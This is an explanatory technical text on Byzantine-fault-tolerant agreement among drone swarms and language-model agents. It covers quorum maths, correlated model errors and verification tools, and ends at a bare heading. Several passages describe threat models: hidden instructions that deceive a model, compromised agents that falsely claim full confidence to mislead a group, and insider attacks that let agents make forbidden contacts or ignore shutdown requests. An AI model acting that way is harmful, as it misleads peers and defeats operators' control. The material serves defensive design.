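Newer models lack some weaknesses of older ones. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) examines how well models recognise a majority in a list of opinions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 recognised it perfectly at every group size, while GPT-4o got worse at spotting a narrow majority as the list grew, unless it was given the finished count. This weakness would prevent consensus only in groups of about 900 or more, so it hardly matters for ten drones. Even so, counting signed votes in code takes little compute and works equally well with any model.

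### Letting models judge and code vote

At the mine, each drone could carry a model that assesses from the photographs whether each site is safe enough to enter. Ordinary code would compare the leader's proposal with the model's answers and handle the votes, locks and certificates as before. The code should query the model only once and save its answers, because a second query might produce different ones.

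The drones should also report which sites are acceptable rather than which one is best. If five drones would accept only site A and the other five only site B, no proposal can get seven votes.

This design limits what an attacker can achieve by deceiving a model. A misleading photograph or a hidden instruction in a message might convince the model that a dangerous site is safe, but the drone's code would still send the same vote to everyone and respect its lock. So unless the attacker also controls the code, the correct drones cannot end up at different sites no matter how many models the attacker deceives, although they could all go to the wrong one.

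Model errors can also stall the vote. Suppose each model wrongly rejects a safe site 5% of the time, independently of the others. If all ten drones are correct and in contact, at least seven will accept the site about 99.9% of the time. If three compromised drones refuse to vote, all seven others must accept it, which happens only 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% of the time. Voting again won't help if the code reuses the saved answers, so the drones need a way to gather new evidence and judge the sites again.

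Models are also slow compared with radio messages. If a model needs 20 seconds to check a proposal, the timeout for each view must be longer than that, and three compromised leaders in a row would delay the group by more than a minute. The drones can avoid this delay by judging both sites before the vote starts.

Free-text votes are also hard to compare. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that classical protocols require agreement on values that are identical to the last byte. Two models may recommend the same plan in different words, and code would count these as votes for different plans. A simple remedy is for the leader to propose one exact text, which the others can only accept or reject.

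Classical consensus protocols such as PBFT and Raft don't check whether a command is sensible. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a correctly formatted command that deletes the only usable backup. If a valid leader proposes it, these protocols can copy the command to every machine. The paper proposes having a quorum of agents judge whether an action is safe in its context before the system carries it out.

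In *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) don't accept the models' agreement as evidence. In their design for managing computer infrastructure, language models can search for proof that an action is safe, but ordinary code has to verify that proof. If a model leaves out part of the proof, the code blocks the action. In their tests, no unsafe action got through as long as the design's assumptions held. The system sometimes blocked safe actions too, an error operators can usually correct afterwards. This approach works when code can check the relevant facts, such as whether a second backup exists, but it is less useful for judging from a photograph whether a roof will hold.

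### Choosing between different answers

Sometimes the agents have to choose among many possible answers, such as solutions to a maths problem. A simple accept-or-reject vote on the leader's answer may then settle for a mediocre one. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, address this with a system called DecentLLMs:

1. Worker agents answer the question independently.
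2. Evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as logical consistency.
3. Code combines the scores for each answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores.
4. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

The geometric median limits the effect of dishonest evaluators. In one example, eight honest evaluators scored the best answer between 66 and 100 out of 100, and a compromised one scored it zero. The geometric median gave a combined score of 88.2, while an ordinary average would have given 78.9. In another test with eight honest evaluators, the system kept choosing an honest worker's answer with up to six compromised evaluators and failed with seven.

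DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71 of 100 multiple-choice questions, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's answer and 50 for a majority vote. However, Jo and Park assumed that the leader in those votes would propose the worst answer that could still get enough votes, instead of running them with real leaders, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of DecentLLMs. The compromised workers were also easy to spot, because they inserted advertisements and changed numbers, but the honest evaluators still made mistakes. In the example above, one wrong answer scored 83.0 while a correct one scored 55.6.

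DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision regardless of how many agents were compromised, while leader-based methods took longer with each compromised leader. It relies on messages arriving within a known time and on most evaluators being honest. A group that expects jamming would therefore first need to agree on the set of scores using a partially synchronous protocol.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, CP-WBFT, that uses the agents' confidence instead. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. An agent switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and code then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. If two agents answer 1 with confidences of 0.4 and 0.6, and a third answers 2 with 0.8, the group chooses 2, because 0.8 is higher than the average of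 0.5 for answer 1.

One version asks the model how confident it is. Another estimates confidence from the model's internal activity, using a small classifier trained to recognise correct answers. In a group of seven agents, all connected to each other and six of them "malicious", the second version raised the agents' average accuracy from 14% to 100% on both maths and safety questions.

Both versions are vulnerable to an agent that misreports its confidence. Reading a model's internal activity doesn't prevent this, because a compromised agent can still send the group a false number. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on a group of seven agents answering 30 commonsense questions. One agent that always reported a confidence of 1.0 cut the group's average accuracy under CP-WBFT from 69% to 14%.

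Their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, does not rely on what agents claim about themselves. Each agent uses its own model to score its answer and those of its neighbours. It then discards up to F of the neighbours' answers that scored lower than its own, starting with the worst, where F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours the designer expects. The agent revises its answer using the rest. On the same commonsense questions, average accuracy stayed at about 69%.

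Lee and colleagues repeated the test with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four honest agents solved competition maths problems alongside three adversaries that again claimed full confidence. The majority of the honest agents reached the right answer on 93.3% of the problems under Self-Anchored Consensus, but on only 10% under CP-WBFT.

Counting the agents' first answers in code and taking the majority would have done better than either method. All four honest agents had solved every problem before any discussion, and four is a majority of seven, so the count would have been right 100% of the time. It would also have needed only seven model calls per question, one for each agent. With six rounds of discussion, Self-Anchored Consensus uses 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 calls.

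Discussion is more useful when some honest agents are weak. On 500 maths problems with smaller models, Self-Anchored Consensus raised the weak agents' accuracy from about 43% to 55–60%, and the strong agents improved slightly. But an overconfident agent may discard its neighbours' correct answers and keep its own wrong one. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, and their method doesn't guarantee that the agents finish with the same answer.

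### Why some studies find language models robust

Zheng and colleagues conclude that language-model agents are more reliable than traditional ones and can often exceed the classical limit of one third compromised. This seems to contradict the number games, in which small groups failed even without an attacker. But the studies tested different abilities:

| Study | Task | Adversaries | Measure of success |
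|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Agree on any starting number | Models told to prevent agreement | All honest agents hold the same valid number |
| Anand and Pappas | Agree on any number | Models told to push values high or low | All honest agents hold the same number |
| Zheng and colleagues | Answer maths and safety questions | Weaker models | Correct answers |
| Lee and colleagues | Answer maths and commonsense questions | Weak models' answers with false confidence | Correct answers |

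A maths problem has a correct answer on which agents can converge. Two capable models can reach the same answer independently, and either can check a neighbour's solution by reworking the problem. The traditional agents in the comparison had fixed answers and could not do this. In the number games, every starting number was equally good, so checking could not help an agent choose one.

The study by Zheng and colleagues also used mild adversaries, which were weaker models trying to answer correctly rather than mislead. In the first maths experiment, six of the seven agents were "malicious", but 63% of all initial answers were correct when every agent could talk to every other. Even if the seventh agent was always right, more than half of the other six agents' answers must have been correct. Each task also had only ten questions, which the researchers picked because strong models usually got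 them right and weak ones didn't.

None of this breaks the one-third limit, which applies to agreement among agents that cannot tell who is lying. An agent that can verify an answer by itself doesn't need a quorum to know the answer is right, but it may still need one to make sure all the agents act on the same answer at the same time.

The choice at the mine can resemble either kind of task. If the photographs clearly show that one roof is about to collapse, good models should reach the same conclusion independently. If both sites look equally safe, the drones are like the agents in the number game and need the protocol in order to agree on one.

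### A replicated service that authorises the agents

A designer can also leave the models out of the vote. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studies SAGA, a system in which a central service keeps a register of agents and their owners. Before one agent contacts another, the service checks whether the second agent's owner allows it. If so, the service supplies a one-time key that lets the two agents set up a temporary access token.

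The agents have to trust this service. Laws and colleagues carried out 16 attacks from inside it. Some let agents make forbidden contacts, and others secretly ignored an owner's request to shut an agent down.

In SAGA-BFT, several replicas of the service run ordinary code and vote on each operation using a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol. Tolerating one compromised replica takes four replicas. Because the replicas vote instead of the AI agents, the number of compromised agents doesn't affect whether the service reaches agreement. This suits a company that runs thousands of agents of varying quality but can protect four computers well.

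Laws and colleagues found that SAGA-BFT handled only about 1% as many of the most common requests as the original service, which tolerates crashes but not lies. Each authorisation took 2.452 seconds instead of 0.323. That is a much smaller problem for language-model agents than for most software, because the models themselves are slow:

| Task for two agents | Model thinking time | Total with original service | Total with SAGA-BFT | Increase |
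|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | 8.3 s | 9.2 s | 11.4 s | 23% |
| Submitting an expense report | 18.6 s | 19.6 s | 21.7 s | 11% |
| Writing a blog post | 34.3 s | 35.5 s | 37.6 s | 6% |

The delay is therefore tolerable for a single task, but the low throughput could be a serious limit when thousands of agents make requests at once. The real overhead may also be higher, because the tests replicated only the database, not the part of the service that makes access decisions, and assumed all the replicas shared a local network. Spreading the replicas across several sites would protect against the loss of one site but add delay.

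Replication also doesn't keep data secret. Each replica stores the users' details, so an attacker who compromises one replica can leak those details while the others continue to agree.

Laws and colleagues offer two alternatives with lower overhead. One compares the service's network traffic with its database and keeps about 95% of the original throughput. The other sends test requests with known correct answers and keeps about 85%. Both detect misbehaviour only after it has begun, so they are better suited to actions the group can undo. A hybrid puts the most sensitive agents on Byzantine fault-tolerant replicas and the rest on monitored ones. With one Byzantine fault-tolerant replica group out of ten, authorisation took 0.632 seconds on average.

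Such a service decides whether an agent has permission to act, but it doesn't assess whether the action is wise. For an irreversible action, the designer can require both the service's approval and favourable judgments from a quorum of the models.

The drones at the mine cannot reach any outside service, so they would have to run the replicas themselves. Each drone's code would then be a voter again, and its model would judge only whether the sites are safe.

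## When the voters share a weakness

With a quorum of seven, the ten drones can tolerate three compromised members (f = 3). The proofs require only that no more than three be compromised at the same time, whatever the cause, so three separate hacks count the same as one bad software update that compromises three drones. Whether f = 3 is enough therefore depends on how likely four or more drones are to fail together.

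Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each drone, independently of the others. The chance of compromising more than three is:

P = Σ C(10, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 4 to 10

If each of ten drones independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the group exceeds its limit of three compromised drones about 1.3% of the time. Now suppose all ten run the same software, and the attacker has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that works on every one of them. The risk to each drone is still 10%, but the group exceeds its limit 10% of the time, almost eight times as often.

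The table also shows an intermediate case in which a flaw shared by all the drones accounts for 2 of the 10 percentage points of risk and the rest is independent. Each entry is the chance that more than f drones are compromised.

| Drones (n) | Limit (f) | Independent failures | Shared flaw causes a fifth of the risk | Shared flaw causes all of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 10% |
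| 40 | 13 | about 1 in 54,000 | 2.0% | 10% |
| 100 | 33 | less than 1 in 10 billion | 2.0% | 10% |

If drones fail independently, a larger group is much safer. But a flaw that every drone shares compromises a hundred drones as easily as ten, so adding drones never brings the risk below the chance of that flaw.

### One exploit or one mistake

An attacker who exploits a shared flaw controls the drones that have it and can make them send conflicting messages to different drones. If the attacker controls four of the ten, they may be able to send the correct drones to different sites.

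A shared mistake causes harm without breaking any voting rule. As in the earlier example of the outdated map, all ten drones may agree on the same wrong site even though none is compromised.

The main defence against exploits is to run different software on different drones. To keep one flaw within the limit of three, the designer can install each version on at most three drones. That takes at least four versions, for example on three, three, three and one drones. Any two broken versions then exceed the limit. If the attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each version, the risk is:

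1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 · 0.1 · 0.9³ ≈ 5.2%

Four versions therefore roughly halve the risk compared with one. A separate version for every drone would cut it to 1.3%, but someone would have to write and maintain all ten. The versions may also share a radio chip, a software library or the key that authorises updates, and a flaw in any of these could still affect every drone. Installing updates on no more than three drones at a time takes much less work and gives the operator a chance to notice a bad update before it reaches the rest.

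### Correct votes for a wrong proposal

Drones that run different software may still make the same mistake if they rely on the same map. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes this kind of failure for AI agents that approve changes to computer systems. It defines an epistemic fault as a wrong judgment by an agent that follows the protocol, and an honest quorum as one whose members all follow the protocol, even if they approve something harmful. He and Yu work at OpenKedge.io, which also develops designs for controlling such agents.

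No rule that only counts signed votes can prevent a group from approving a bad choice when enough voters make the same mistake. Suppose seven drones vote for site A when its roof is sound, and the same seven send identical votes when it is cracked. A rule that approves the site in the first case must also approve it in the second, because the votes are the same. To tell the cases apart, the group needs a reliable check of the roof or a justified limit on how many drones can be wrong together.

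He and Yu take the second option and add two numbers to the usual n, f and q. The number e is how many correct agents may approve the same bad proposal, and u is how many may fail to approve a good one. Both are limits that hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The quorum must then meet three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that compromised and mistaken agents together cannot approve a bad proposal.
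- 2q − n > f, the usual safety condition. Mistaken agents don't count here because they never vote for both sites.
- q ≤ n − f − u, so that a good proposal can still pass.

For ten drones with f = 3 and q = 7, these conditions allow e = 3 but only u = 0, so the group cannot tolerate even one correct drone rejecting a safe site by mistake. Tolerating one such rejection requires 12 drones and a quorum of eight.

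He and Yu illustrate the conditions with two hypothetical committees, each with seven agents, of whom at most one is compromised. In a committee of seven copies of one model, they assume that up to five correct agents approve a bad change and up to two fail to approve a good one. The quorum would have to be at least seven and at most four, so no quorum size works. For a committee drawn from three model families, they lower those limits to two and one, and a quorum of five works. The example shows that diversity could make a quorum workable if it reduced shared errors that much, but He and Yu ran no experiment to test whether it does.

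Measuring e is difficult because the dangerous cases are rare. If a committee makes no unsafe decision in 300 independent test cases, the designer can rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not one of 0.5%. Similarly, Butler and Finelli of NASA found in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the very high reliability life-critical software needs. An attacker can also look for unusual cases the tests left out, and a model update may make old measurements useless. He and Yu suggest that measurements should typically expire after 30 days, or at once if a model changes.

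### Counting shared sources

A designer who can't estimate these probabilities can still trace where the agents get their information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes counting how many sources must fail before enough reviewers could be misled into approving an action. This count, called the structural epistemic cut, includes each reviewer's own judgment as a source.

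In their example, three of five reviewers must approve an action, and three of the five read the same outdated measurements. One bad source can produce all three approvals, so the cut is one. Adding reviewers doesn't help if three approvals are still enough, because the same three can approve the action. Requiring four approvals from the original five would raise the cut to two, since one more reviewer would also have to be wrong.

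At the mine, where seven votes decide, an outdated map that reaches seven drones can produce a wrong decision by itself, so the cut is one. If the map reaches only six drones and the others have separate information, a wrong decision requires a second fault, so the cut is two.

The proposed admission rule works as follows:

1. The reviewers vote. If too few approve, the system refuses the action.
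2. If enough approve, a controller uses the system's logs to work out which sources each reviewer relied on. It treats unknown sources as shared.
3. The controller calculates the cut and allows the action only if the cut and the number of reviewers both reach preset minimums.
4. Otherwise, the operators replace some reviewers, find separate evidence or change the number of approvals required. The reviewers then vote again.

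The cut depends on how far back the designer traces each source. Two reviewers may use different services that read the same database. If both must approve, the cut is two when the designer counts only the services, but one when the designer also counts the database. Missing or forged logs can also make the cut look larger than it is.

He and Yu support the method with proofs and a simulation. When two of three simulated reviewers had to approve, a fault in their shared evidence led to unsafe approvals in 97.3% of cases. Labelling the reviewers as different models reduced this only to 96.8%, while giving them separate evidence reduced it to 6.7%. But the reviewers were simulated by random draws with error rates that He and Yu chose, so the results confirm that the program matches the theory but don't show how real models behave.

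He and Yu also wrote 120 tasks for testing real models, but they report no model results. In one task, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. A faulty monitor shows no active queries, but the network traffic and the database's own status show that people are still using it. Three reviewers who see only the monitor may all approve the deletion, but if two of them saw the other sources instead, they could outvote the third.

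### When agents copy each other's mistakes

Even agents with separate sensors can share a mistake if they adjust their judgments to match their neighbours'. In *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this in networks of 300 to 500 drones, each connected to ten neighbours. Malicious drones kept reporting false observations. Some honest neighbours adopted these observations and passed them on, which misled more drones in the next round.

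Under a strong attack, the share of misled honest drones rose from zero to about 60%. A central computer then estimated the truth from all the reports. Its accuracy fell towards zero when it used a model that assumed honest drones made independent errors at a fixed rate.

Ren and colleagues corrected this by predicting how many honest drones had been misled at each moment. The prediction depends on the quality of the sensors, the share of malicious drones and how aggressively they lie. With this correction, accuracy stayed close to 100% in most of the simulated attacks but fell in the most extreme ones, where malicious drones outnumbered honest ones two to one. The method needs a good model of the attacker, and Ren and colleagues leave attackers who change tactics to future work. It also relies on a central computer, which the drones at the mine don't have.

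A simpler precaution for the ten drones is to have each one sign and save its judgment of both roofs before it hears any others. This alone could lose the benefit of discussion, since the agents in Gao's tests did much better when they explained their estimates. The drones could therefore exchange photographs and measurements after saving their first judgments, and then judge again. If several drones change their minds, the records would show whether that happened after they saw new evidence or only after they heard what the others thought.

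### How often separate programs fail together

Engineers have long hoped that separately written programs would make different mistakes, so that a majority vote would remove most of them. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million random inputs.

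The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson suggested that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work separately.

Voting still cut failures by a factor of about 17. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for majority votes among three. If three programs with the average failure rate had failed independently, the majority-vote failure rate would have been about 3 × 0.0007² ≈ 0.0000015, some 27 times lower than the actual one. Critics argued that a stricter development process would have made the failures independent. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had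 not tested this, and that a NASA-led study of 20 other programs had also rejected independence.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI, in three languages and with models from several companies. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the first circle can be far larger.

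Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. This probably overstates the benefit for a group of good programs, because one program caused more than half of all the individual failures and the others could usually outvote it.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt or the programming language made much less difference than changing the model.

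Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) analysed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random wrong answers. Humans would probably exceed 33% too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, so using better models may not solve the problem.

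In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote often selected a wrong one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For n equally accurate forecasters with a correlation of r between their errors, the average forecast is as precise as that of this many independent forecasters:

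n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

With a correlation of r = 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and ten are worth about 1.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes most forecasts wrong in the same direction, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

These results make it risky to calculate a group's reliability from the error rate of one agent. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that a majority vote among five agents cuts a 5% error rate to 0.11%. The calculation assumes independent errors, which they justify by using different random seeds and sampling settings. If all five agents misunderstood the same 1% of tasks in the same way, the group's error rate could not fall below 1%, about nine times their figure.

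### What each remedy leaves shared

Using different models helps, but the designer should choose them by testing which ones fail on the same cases, because coming from different companies is weak evidence that models fail independently. In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, some pairs of models had much less overlap in their failures than others. Accuracy matters too, because adding weak models for variety can make the majority vote less accurate.

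If every drone relies on the same bad map, changing the models will help little, but using separate data sources addresses the problem directly. At the mine, some drones could judge the roof from photographs, others from laser measurements and others from radar. Each source has to be good enough for a judgment on its own, or more drones will reject safe sites and block the vote. The sources may also fail together, since thick dust can spoil both photographs and laser measurements.

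Separate sources also make faults easier to notice. In the simulation by He and Yu, a fault in one source made the reviewers disagree in about 91% of cases when their evidence was separate and 26% when it was shared. The group could treat unexpected disagreement as a reason to stop and gather more evidence, even if enough members have approved. Similarly, the system that controls the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310 runs two different programs and disconnects if their outputs differ too much, according to Knight and Leveson. This comparison cannot catch a mistake that both programs make in the same way.

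For facts that ordinary code can verify, a deterministic check is better than another agent's vote. Before a copy of a database is deleted, code can count its active connections and refuse the deletion if there are any, however many agents have approved it. But if every agent runs the same check on the same faulty reading, the check adds another shared weakness. The code should therefore read the connections from the database itself, not from the monitor that the agents used.

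Human approval can catch mistakes that the models share, as long as the person has information from another source. Someone who reads only the agents' summary depends on the same map or monitor as the agents. Before the drones go in, a mining engineer could inspect recent survey data and rule out an unsafe entrance. Once the drones are out of radio range, nobody can approve their choice, so the operator has to decide in advance whether to let them enter on their own judgment.

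## Checking a design or a published claim

An operator must decide whether to trust the drones' design before letting them enter the mine on their own judgment. The design documents may cite a proof, a simulation or a success rate, but any of these may be based on a weaker attacker or a better radio link than the drones will encounter.

### Five checks, in order

1. Recompute the quorum from n and f. It should satisfy 2q − n ≥ f + 1 and q ≤ n − f. Check too that n counts every member, including those out of contact, and that q counts matching votes, since a count of replies proves much less.
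2. Find out what the simulated attacker could do. An agent that stays silent, votes at random or tells everyone the same lie is much easier to withstand than several agents that collude and equivocate. In one of the number games with language models, for example, compromised agents had to send everyone the same message.
3. Look for lost messages and a split group. Dropping 5% of packets at random is very different from jamming six neighbouring drones for ten minutes. Killing agents, as in the tests of SWARM+, doesn't imitate a split either.
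4. Ask what each machine physically does at a halt. "Safe halt" may mean hovering, landing or cutting the motors. The answer should include the stopping distance, the battery reserve and the part that enforces the halt if an attacker controls the main computer.
5. Identify the kind of evidence. A proof, a model check, a simulation and a field test support different conclusions.

The quorum comes first because the sum takes a minute and no experiment can rescue a quorum that is too small.

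| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The property holds for every group size and every run that the assumptions allow | Whether the assumptions are true and the code follows the protocol |
| Model check | The property holds in every state that a small model can reach | Larger groups, the real code, anything missing from the model |
| Fault injection | The real code behaves correctly in the scenarios that the testers ran | All other scenarios |
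| Simulation | How often and how fast the group decides under chosen conditions | Other conditions and cleverer attackers |
| Field test | The machines, sensors and radios work together in a real place | Rare failures and attacks that nobody tried |

One project may offer several kinds of evidence. RoboRebound, for instance, ran its trusted processors on a real robot but tested attacks on large groups only in simulation.

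### Writing the properties down

"The swarm is safe" is too vague to check. For the ten drones, the designer can replace it with two short formulas. The first rules out conflicting certificates. For any two certificates c and d made of second votes:

decision(c) = decision(d) ⇒ value(c) = value(d)

In words, two certificates of second votes about the same decision must name the same site. The formula has to specify second votes because two certificates of first votes can name different sites if they come from different views, as when drone 3 locked on B and drone 2 later locked on A. If the formula forbade this, a correct protocol would fail the check.

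The second formula rules out any act without a current lease. If drone a works on task k at time t, some lease L must cover it:

acts(a, k, t) ⇒ there is an L with holder(L) = a, task(L) = k and t < expiry(L)

Here "acts" has to exclude braking and avoiding collisions, which a drone must do even without a lease. The model also needs to let each drone's clock run slightly fast or slow, because otherwise the design would pass even without the safety margin at the end of each lease. If no trusted hardware enforces the lease, the formula can cover only correct drones.

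A group that never does anything satisfies both formulas. The designer therefore also needs a liveness property stating that every correct drone eventually decides if at most f drones are compromised and messages eventually start arriving on time. As a quick test, the designer can also search for a run in which a drone enters the mine. If there is none, the model probably contains a mistake.

### What a model check covers

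TLA+ is a language for specifying concurrent systems, in which several things happen at once. Leslie Lamport, who helped pose the generals' problem, designed it. A specification lists the system's variables, its possible starting states and the steps that can change them, such as "drone 4 casts a first vote for A". A program called TLC then tries every possible step from each starting state and each new state it reaches, until it finds no more. If a formula that should hold in every state fails in one, TLC prints the steps that led there.

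Within the model, this covers every order of events, including ones that no tester would think of. But the number of states grows very quickly. In one round of voting, each correct drone has voted for A, for B or not at all, and each compromised drone has sent a vote for A, B, both or neither. Four drones, one of them compromised, give 3³ × 4 = 108 combinations. Ten drones with three compromised give 3⁷ × 4³ = 139,968, and a second round raises this to almost 20 billion. Tracking which drones have received each message adds many more states.

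Designers check small groups, which can hide an error in the general rule. For example, a quorum of 2f + 1 works in groups of four and seven but fails in a group of five. Checking at least one group size that is not of the form 3f + 1 can reveal this kind of error.

TLC also does not check whether the specification's assumptions are true. If the modelled attacker cannot equivocate, a simple majority vote passes. A single-agent model, like the one Sharma checked, cannot reveal conflicts between agents. A lease can expire on time in the model while the real drone needs another 22.5 metres to stop.

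A general proof is not limited by size. *Formal Verification of Blockchain Nonforking* (2025) describes a proof that a blockchain protocol never splits into conflicting histories, even as participants join and leave. The proof covers runs of any length, and the proof checker ACL2 verifies it in one minute. The paper notes that machine checking has uncovered errors in published proofs of similar protocols, so a proof checked only by people deserves a little less confidence.

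Some specifications are not yet complete enough for either method. In October 2026, Goujon published part of a TLA+ specification for agreement among software agents. Each agent can be in one of four states (idle, proposing, committed or failed), and any two committed agents must have compatible actions. Goujon states that the specification cannot yet run because it lacks the starting state, the full set of steps and several definitions. Goujon leaves checking small instances with TLC for future work.

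The excerpt is still useful because it states its assumptions, which are that the attacker may equivocate and that safety doesn't depend on timing. However, two of its formulas need correcting before anyone runs them. The safety formula covers all agents, but it should cover only correct ones, because no protocol can keep the actions of compromised agents compatible. The liveness formula requires every agent to end up committed or failed, so a run in which all of them fail would satisfy it. The design also has no way to change leaders yet. Goujon's last defence is a separate checkpoint that blocks any action without a signed authorisation, whatever the agents have agreed.

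### Testing the code with duplicate nodes

An implementation of a correct protocol can still have bugs. Testing it against compromised agents is awkward because someone has to program the attacks, and developers tend to think of the ones they have already guarded against. *Twins* (Bano, Sonnino and colleagues, 2020) avoids writing attack code by running two copies of the same node with the same signing keys. Both copies follow the protocol, but to the other nodes they look like one node that contradicts itself.

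Suppose drone 1 leads a group of four and has a twin. One copy prefers site A and can reach only drone 2, while the other prefers site B and can reach only drones 3 and 4. Drone 2 then receives a proposal for A, and drones 3 and 4 receive one for B, as if a compromised leader had equivocated. If both copies vote, drone 1 appears to vote twice. The tester can also imitate a lost lock by letting one copy lock on a site in view 1 and then letting only the other copy take part in view 2.

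Bano and colleagues built a generator of test scenarios for DiemBFT, the consensus software of a payment system that Facebook was developing. The generator varies the leaders and the links between nodes in each round, and skips scenarios that differ only in the names of the nodes. They could run 44 million scenarios a day.

The researchers found no errors in DiemBFT, so they checked whether their tests could detect errors at all. First they gave twins to f + 1 nodes, one more than the protocol tolerates, and conflicting decisions appeared within seconds. Then they planted three subtle bugs in the code, and the tests exposed all three with only f twins. Every test of a drone swarm should include a similar step, because a test that finds no errors may be unable to detect them.

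Bano and colleagues also expressed attacks on other protocols as Twins scenarios:

| Protocol | Problem | Nodes | Length of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-HotStuff, early version | Conflicting decisions | 4 | 11 rounds |
| Zyzzyva | Conflicting decisions | 4 | 2 changes of leader |
| FaB | Leaders stop making proposals | 4 | 3 changes of leader |
| Sync HotStuff, early version | Vulnerable to a timing attack | 5 | 2 changes of leader |

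Only the Fast-HotStuff flaw was new. That protocol committed after two phases but did not require them to be in consecutive rounds, so a divided network could build two branches and commit both. The Zyzzyva flaw went unnoticed for 11 years after the protocol was published, while other researchers built systems on it. Bano and colleagues constructed the known attacks themselves instead of searching for them, but they estimate their generator would cover such scenarios within minutes. All four attacks are short and need at most five nodes, which suggests that tests on small groups can catch serious mistakes.

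Twins cannot imitate every kind of compromised agent. Each copy reacts correctly to the messages it receives, so it never sends a message that the protocol would not produce. Bano and colleagues also don't know which timing attacks the method misses and have no general theory of its coverage.

Other tools fill some of the gaps. *From Bracha to Coded MBRB* (2026) mentions ByzzFuzz, which randomly alters messages, and ByzzBench, which compares testing methods. Its own experiments on broadcast software use silent nodes, random message loss and an equivocating sender, which it states are not an exhaustive test. Simulators can also include equivocation. In *QUANTAS 2 An Abstract, Concrete and Byzantine Simulator*, Oglio and Nesterenko (2026) ran PBFT with equivocation and Raft with crashes. Designers therefore have few technical reasons to simulate only silent agents.

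Language models can now find some of these bugs. *Agora* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) divided the work among three agents. One coordinated the search, one proposed situations in which a protocol might fail, and one wrote and ran tests for them. The agents found 15 previously unknown safety bugs in existing code for four consensus protocols: nine in EPaxos, four in HotStuff and one each in Raft and BullShark. Without this division of work, the same models found 22 ordinary programming errors but none of the 15 safety bugs. A published proof of HotStuff or Raft is therefore weak evidence that a particular implementation is safe to install on a drone.

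### A formal model without a field test

*BLADE-SWARM Governance Node* (2026), released in May, addresses a problem much like the one at the mine. It is meant for swarms that may have compromised members and face radio interference. The design combines quorum certificates, a safe halt and authority gating, which makes actions depend on valid authority. The release includes a research paper, a TLA+ specification, a verification report, a browser-based simulator and an audit of the simulation.

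The evidence in the release comes from simulation and a formal model. The release reports no field tests, live-radio tests or tests with physical control hardware connected to the simulation. It describes the simulator as illustrative, so successful runs demonstrate the rules but don't measure how often a real swarm would fail.

The release's public summary names the mechanisms but not the quorum rule or the conditions that trigger a halt. A designer should determine both from the paper and the specification before using the release. Even a flawless model check would not test the radio, brakes or battery.

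### Can twelve robots tolerate four attackers?

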